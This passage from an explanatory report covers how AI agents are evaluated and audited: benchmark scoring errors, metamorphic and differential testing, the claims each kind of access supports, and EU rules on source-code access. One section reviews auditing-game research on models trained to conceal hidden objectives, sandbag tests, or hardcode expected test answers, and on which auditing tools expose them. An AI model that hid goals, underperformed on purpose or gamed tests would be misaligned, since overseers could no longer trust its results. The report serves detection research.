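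Half of the AndroidWorld runs lack a record of the phone's final state, so the evidence is consistent with either a poor agent or a fairly good one. The evidence for τ³-bench retail is nearly complete, but the reported score is still too high. The benchmark passed 231 of the 300 runs, while the evidence could support at most 213. In 24 runs, the score disagreed with what the agent had done.

These ranges reflect missing evidence, so unlike confidence intervals, they don't narrow just because there are more runs. Running AndroidWorld ten times as often would leave the range just as wide if the software still didn't save the final state. The airline could narrow its range by asking the payment company about the 30 timeouts. The ranges also depend on somebody judging the evidence correctly. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two AI systems, Codex and Claude, judged runs with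 and without the screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of Codex's verdicts and 13 of Claude's.

A well-documented success may still be luck. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined one run that a benchmark had recorded as a pass. Running the grader again gave the same verdict, but the agent passed only three of five repeats of the task.

### Testing without a reference answer

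Testers can sometimes find mistakes by comparing a system's answers with each other, even when they don't know the correct ones. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. In an example from Barr and colleagues, a tester may not know the value of *e* to the power 0.3, but knows that multiplying it by *e* to the power −0.3 must give 1. If a program's two results don't multiply to 1, apart from rounding, the program is wrong.

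Similar rules apply to the airline agent:

- Rewording a request for a refund should not change the amount.
- Listing the passengers in a different order should not change the total fare.
- Asking for flights under $300 should not return any flight that is missing from the same search without a price limit.

An outside tester can check all of these through the chat window, as long as fares and bookings don't change between queries. Researchers have already tested chatbots this way by replacing words with synonyms or leaving words out.

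As in mutation testing of agents, testers have to compare rates over many runs instead of single replies. Suppose the agent approves a refund in 92 of 100 runs with one wording and in 78 of 100 with another. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 24, so the wording probably matters. If it does, at least one of the two approval rates is wrong, but the test can't show which.

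The rule itself may also be wrong. Chen switched the simulated customers from English to Chinese, which one might expect to make no difference. One agent sometimes stalled, sending a string of almost empty replies. The switch raised the share of stalled runs from 6.5% to 13.2% in the retail tasks but lowered it from 9.7% to 4.3% in the airline tasks. Chen doesn't treat these differences as proof of a fault, because a message in another language is a different input and an agent may legitimately respond to it differently.

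Differential testing keeps the input the same and changes the system. The airline's engineers could write a small program that calculates refunds directly from the fare rules and compare its results with the agent's. They could also send the same requests to the old and new versions of the agent, or to agents built on different models. *DeepXplore* used the same idea to find errors in neural networks.

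If two answers disagree about a refund amount, at least one is wrong, and a person can review just those cases. Agreement is weaker evidence. Barr and colleagues describe the second program as one produced independently, for instance by a different team working in a different programming language, but two agents that use the same model or read the same ambiguous fare rule may make the same mistake. Comparing with the previous version relies on that version being right, and it also raises an alarm whenever the airline deliberately changes its policy.

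Both methods miss consistent errors. If the agent refunds non-refundable fares no matter how the passenger phrases the request, and the old version did the same, every comparison will pass.

### What these methods cannot restore

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates that the airline's judge missed 11 faulty runs among the 900 it passed, but doesn't identify them. If one of the 11 was a refund to the wrong person, someone still has to read through the passed runs or wait for a complaint to find it.

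Chen could correct the τ-bench results only because the software had saved the tool calls and the database could be reset. The same checks didn't work on AppWorld because outside software could not rebuild the reference solution's final state from the saved calls. A tester with only the chat window has no tool calls to replay.

Even a complete record can't settle whether a system acted correctly if the rule it was meant to follow is too vague. Suppose an airline's policy requires a check only on "large refunds", and the system issues a $500 refund without one. A perfect trace would show that the system skipped the check, but not whether that was a mistake. Two experienced employees might disagree, and labelling more runs would only measure how often they do. Someone at the airline has to decide what counts as "large" before anyone can grade that refund as correct or incorrect.

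## What can be claimed with each kind of access

Once the airline defines a "large" refund as $500 or more, one trace of the agent issuing a $500 refund without a check proves that the agent has a fault. The trace doesn't show how often passengers encounter that fault or whether the agent has others, and each of those claims needs different evidence.

### Four types of claim

Most claims in an evaluation are of four kinds: a fault exists, the tests reached a given part, failures occur at a given rate, or a fault is absent.

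| Claim | Access it needs | Ground truth it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fault exists | Black-box if the fault shows in the output; otherwise a record of the process | An oracle for one run |
| The tests reached a given part | White-box, or a grey-box record that identifies the part | An inventory that lists the part, and a record that it ran |
| Failures occur at a given rate | Black-box if failures show in the output, plus a representative sample of real use | An oracle with known error rates |
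| A fault is absent | White-box for narrow claims about ordinary code; no access is enough for everything a model might do | An exact definition of the fault, and a full list of the places where it could arise |

Outsiders can often show that a fault exists, because one confirmed example is enough to prove it. AgentEval detected the unconfirmed $8,872 cancellation from the chat alone, although the researchers used the policy and the tool calls to verify it.

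An inventory and an execution record show only that a part ran. To claim that the tests also checked what the part did, an evaluator needs an oracle. An outsider can claim to have tested a behaviour, such as cancelling a booking, but not the particular check or prompt behind it.

Estimating a failure rate depends more on the sample than on access to the source code. The airline's engineers could know every line of the agent's code and still not know how often it fails if they have run only 30 scripted conversations. A consumer group could make a good estimate with a chat window, a random sample of real requests and a way to confirm payments.

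The hardest claim to support is that a system never does something, because it covers runs that nobody has seen. Source code can support narrow versions of this claim. Suppose every refund passes through one function, which rejects any amount above the booking's recorded price. If an engineer confirms that no other code can reach the payment service, they can say that no single refund will exceed that price, whatever the model writes. This holds only for the build they checked. Nobody can make a similar argument for "the agent never misstates the fare rules", because the model composes each reply and no current method can predict all of them from its weights.

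Running more tests of the same kind rarely supports a different type of claim. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes a similar point about 16 benchmarks, none of which measured whether a system helps its users verify what it tells them. It concludes that adding more benchmarks like these "increases the volume of evidence, but not the level of evidence".

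Three statements about the airline agent show how overstated claims can be revised to match the evidence. The engineers make the first two and the outside tester makes the third.

| Overstated | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| "Our tests cover all of the agent's tools." | "In build 4.2.0, our tests ran all 8 tools that passengers can reach. They did not run the 2 tools behind the switch, 3 of the 6 checks or 1 of the 4 prompts." |
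| "The agent gets fewer than 1% of conversations wrong." | "We drew 300 of June's conversations at random. A judging model flagged 15, and people found no fault in any of them. The judge misses about 17% of faults, so we put June's failure rate below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence." |
| "The agent doesn't share passengers' card details." | "No reply in our 40 conversations contained card details. We could not see where the agent's tools send data." |

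The 1.2% in the second row is the usual 1% bound for 300 tests without a failure, divided by 0.83 because the judge misses some failures. This calculation treats the 83% as exact, although it is an estimate.

### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so their results depend on guesses about which ones matter, and those guesses may miss a rare trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

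With the model's weights, auditors can use gradients to search for harmful inputs efficiently and train the model further to look for dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. With source code, data and documentation, they can trace a problem to the decision that caused it and design tests around likely weaknesses. Companies worry that such access would expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could analyse a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it, or work in a secure facility under legal duties like those in other industries. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

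Their argument establishes which techniques each kind of access makes possible, but not how many more faults auditors find as a result. Auditors may lack the time or skill to use the access they are given.

Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is sometimes insufficient but defend it as the minimum every auditor should have. When an auditor sends a request and gets a harmful reply, the system certainly produced that reply. Other evidence is less conclusive. For example, the leaked Claude Code files contained features that looked finished but had not shipped. Black-box tests also cost less, work on systems with very different designs, and remain usable when a company replaces its model. Cen and Alur think that access to everything behind a model is often unnecessary.

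They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose the law allows the airline to mishandle at most 1% of refund requests, and an auditor tests 300 at random. If the law presumes that the airline complies, the auditor must find at least seven failures to overturn that presumption at the usual 5% level. If the law presumes that it doesn't comply, the airline must handle all 300 correctly. With one to six failures, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. Setting these terms in advance also helps an auditor work out what evidence is missing and whether getting it would take more access.

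Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box audits cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Some faults also never reach the output, as with SINGED's counterfeit programs, so no number of requests will expose them. The auditor knows that a reply came from the service, but may not know which version produced it. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that providers sometimes switch to a weaker or compressed model when they are overloaded, without telling evaluators, or update a model halfway through an evaluation.

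*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 position paper, questions whether understanding a model's internals should decide if a company may deploy it. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, outcome records, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee that it behaves well. The paper cites a study in a clinical setting that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal state and how well its output reflected that hazard.

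The paper proposes six safeguards for a deployment: a defined area of use, a way to check outputs, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a route of appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so an airline with five of them would score 0. The paper calls this measure "Verification Coverage", but it shows whether safeguards around a system are in place, not which components the tests ran.

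The surgeon comparison supports less than it seems to, because colleagues watch surgeons at work and hospitals record what they did as well as how the patient fared. An execution trace is closer to that record than to a brain scan, so a regulator could accept the paper's argument about model internals and still ask for source code and traces. The safeguards also depend on what people can observe, since a passenger cannot appeal against a leak of card details that nobody has noticed. Many existing products would also fail this standard. According to a review that the paper cites, only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

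Much of the disagreement arises because each side has different claims in mind. Casper and colleagues focus mainly on finding faults, Cen and Alur on testing compliance with methods that work across many systems, and *The Open-Box Fallacy* on permission to deploy. None of them argues that black-box tests are always enough. Researchers have begun to measure how much auditors gain from the weights, which is a separate question.

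### What model internals add in practice

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see whether auditors can find it. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they have ground truth for scoring the auditors.

The best-known auditing game is Anthropic's from 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective. This shows that auditors can uncover something a model has learned to hide. It is weak evidence about the value of any particular kind of access, because the teams also differed in skill and luck, and people who know the answer can't repeat the search.

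Another game involved sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. They describe several promising methods that use model internals, but they tried them only after they knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked in the game itself. They also could not estimate a detection rate because there was only one team of auditors.

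AuditBench avoids these limits by using an AI agent as the auditor, since an agent can start every search with no memory of the last one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They installed each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

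The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and write its system prompt. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. It ran 16 times on each model in each configuration and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. This standard is generous, since a developer would waste a lot of time checking nine false suspicions alongside one real one.

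| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assisted text completion | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The auditor writes the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| None | Chat and system prompt only | 35.5% |
| Petri | Another automated auditor supplies transcripts | 30.9% |
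| Honesty steering | Changes the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Honesty steering is the only method in this table that uses model internals. "Assisted" means a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. Without that help, the same three tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the auditor often used them badly or not at all. The auditor never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

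Whether the five internals tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the weaker training against confession, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and made almost no difference on models trained with conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the conversation-trained ones.

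Results for some individual behaviours were also mixed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can label, raised that to 8. A tool that describes activations in ordinary language raised it to 14, but assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each reached 15 without using the internals. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internals tools helped the auditor find this. With assisted user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, the auditor found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. The model wrote messages from users at Anthropic, and the auditor followed up that clue.

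A tool could also supply good evidence that the auditor failed to use. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with the auditor using it, and a more capable auditor might get more from the same internals. Honesty steering did harm because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have.

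The three best tools count as black-box because they don't read the model's activations, but most outsiders couldn't use them on a finished product. The tools require direct control over the text that goes into the model. A passenger using the airline's chat window can't write the start of the agent's reply or remove the chat format. The passenger also can't write the system prompt, which AuditBench's auditor could always write. AuditBench is evidence that good access to a model's inputs can be worth more than access to its weights, but it isn't evidence that a chat window gives an auditor enough access.

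#### When a model explains itself

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer depends on how honestly a model explains its decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a hidden rule to ten facts. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to confidently give a false one. An AI agent saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

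| What the agent saw | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and the best internals tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked slightly better than examining their internals. When they didn't, the best internals tool, relevance patching, added about four or five points. It estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision. Sparse autoencoders and two other popular methods gave no reliable benefit.

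Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internals tool can add:

```
gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)
```

Here *I* is the information, in nats, that the tool adds about the model's decision beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new case provide. If a tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most ten percentage points. If it only repeats what the agent could already learn by asking, *I* is zero and accuracy can't rise. So comparing an internals tool with an auditor who never asked the model to explain itself can make the tool look better than it is.

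The agent identified the facts the rule used much better with relevance patching than with the ten decisions alone. In the group without explanations, it scored 78.4% with relevance patching and 61.6% with the decisions alone, on a measure that combines how many of the right facts it named and how few wrong ones. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model relies on an applicant's postcode may care more about identifying those facts than about predicting the next decision.

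#### How the test models affect the result

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that these results depend partly on how researchers build the test models. They trained 163 models to each have one of three biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and then audited them. All three internals tools they tried helped reveal the racial bias, but honesty steering made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Auditors without access to internals did better the more openly a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). This fits the finding from *Pando* that asking works well when a model explains itself.

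Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 of the *Pando* models, because the original training had damaged the models' ability to hold an ordinary conversation. One of the methods that had seemed useless was the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. After the retraining, it improved most on the models that recovered most of their general abilities. This is only a correlation, but some of *Pando*'s negative results may come from damaged test models rather than poor tools.

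Real faults may also be easier or harder to find than planted ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether the gains in these games carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The evidence so far supports adding internals tools to extensive black-box testing, especially when auditors suspect that a model's explanations are false, but it doesn't justify assuming that an audit with access to the weights was more thorough than one without.

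None of these experiments tested access to source code, so AuditBench is not a reason to refuse that access. Reading a model's activations would not reveal, for example, that three of the airline's checks never ran.

### When the law opens the source code

Most outside evaluators get only the access a developer agrees to share. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, this is often only black-box access through a programming interface. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, with full access to model internals in the third and most experimental level. They consider the second level clearly within reach for leading companies today.

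The EU AI Act gives public authorities a legal route to source code. The text in the European Commission's *Article 74* covers market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the Act. Under paragraph 13, they can see the source code of a high-risk AI system if they make a reasoned request and meet both of these conditions:

- They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III, Section 2.
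- Testing, auditing and other checks based on the provider's data and documentation "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

Paragraph 12 gives the authorities easier access to other material. The provider must grant them full access to documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets where this is relevant and necessary for their work. Paragraph 14 requires the authorities to keep what they obtain confidential. These paragraphs don't mention the model's weights.

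The Act therefore treats source code as a last resort, much as Cen and Alur would start with outside tests and add access only when needed. This approach suits faults that leave some sign in the output or the documents, but it is less suitable for hidden faults, because an authority whose tests all pass may see no reason to call those tests insufficient. The authority could instead try to argue that tests are insufficient for the type of claim it has to establish. For example, if it has to establish that a safety check runs on every application, and the documents contain no execution record, no number of replies from the system will settle the question. It is not yet clear how authorities and courts will interpret "insufficient".

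The power has little practical use yet. Article 74 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, set later dates for the requirements that an authority would be checking. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their connection with products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Until those dates, it is hard to see how an authority could show that it needs source code to assess compliance with the requirements.

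High-risk systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so many will stay outside the rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For an agent whose developers change it every few days, whether the rules apply will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

The July regulation also gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to obtain source code. The office will supervise many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. It can ask for the code informally or issue a binding decision, and a company that defies a decision risks a fine. It can also order companies to explain their systems, and appoint independent experts to help it. Those experts might then see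 source code that they could not demand themselves.

Article 74 doesn't give passengers, journalists or independent researchers any access. The airline's agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so even an authority couldn't use paragraph 13 to read its code. A system that screens job applicants probably would be high-risk.

### What a report should state

Casper and colleagues conclude that readers cannot interpret an audit properly unless they know what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Singapore AISI adds that results from different systems are hard to compare, and calls for shared reporting standards that don't oversimplify the context. A reader who wants to check any of the four types of claim needs at least five pieces of information. For the airline agent, two honest reports might contain the following:

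| | The airline's engineers | The outside tester |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Source code, with probes in the harness; no access to the model's weights | Chat window only |
| Version tested | Build 4.2.0, with its fingerprint, switch positions and the model version that the provider reported | Unknown; 40 conversations between 3 and 14 June |
| Inventory | 20 components: 10 tools, 6 checks and 4 prompts | 11 components inferred from replies; total unknown |
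| Oracle and its error | A judging model that caught 83% of 89 faulty runs and passed 95% of 200 correct ones | Two people who compared replies with the published fare rules; they could not confirm payments |
| Parts not reached | 2 tools that are switched off, 3 checks and 1 prompt | Unknown; an estimate suggests at least 4 more components |

Evaluators should describe their access by listing what they could see and do, not just by giving a label such as "white-box". They should also list any limits that affected the work, such as a cap on the number of requests. If a fault in the provider's interface interrupted some runs, they should report how many and whether they repeated or excluded them.

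An outside tester who cannot learn the system's version can still look for signs that it changed during the evaluation. The tester could send the same 20 questions several times on the first and last days and compare the answers. A difference larger than the usual variation between runs would suggest that the evaluation covered more than one version. Similar answers wouldn't prove that nothing had changed, since an update might affect only other requests.

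The list of parts not reached should name each part and give the reason. The two tools behind the switch pose no risk to passengers today, but the three idle checks are live and nobody knows whether they work. Readers can't see this difference if the report gives only a count, such as "6 of 20 components not reached". If they have the names and hear next month that the airline has turned on the switch, they will know that passengers are now using two tools that this test suite never ran.
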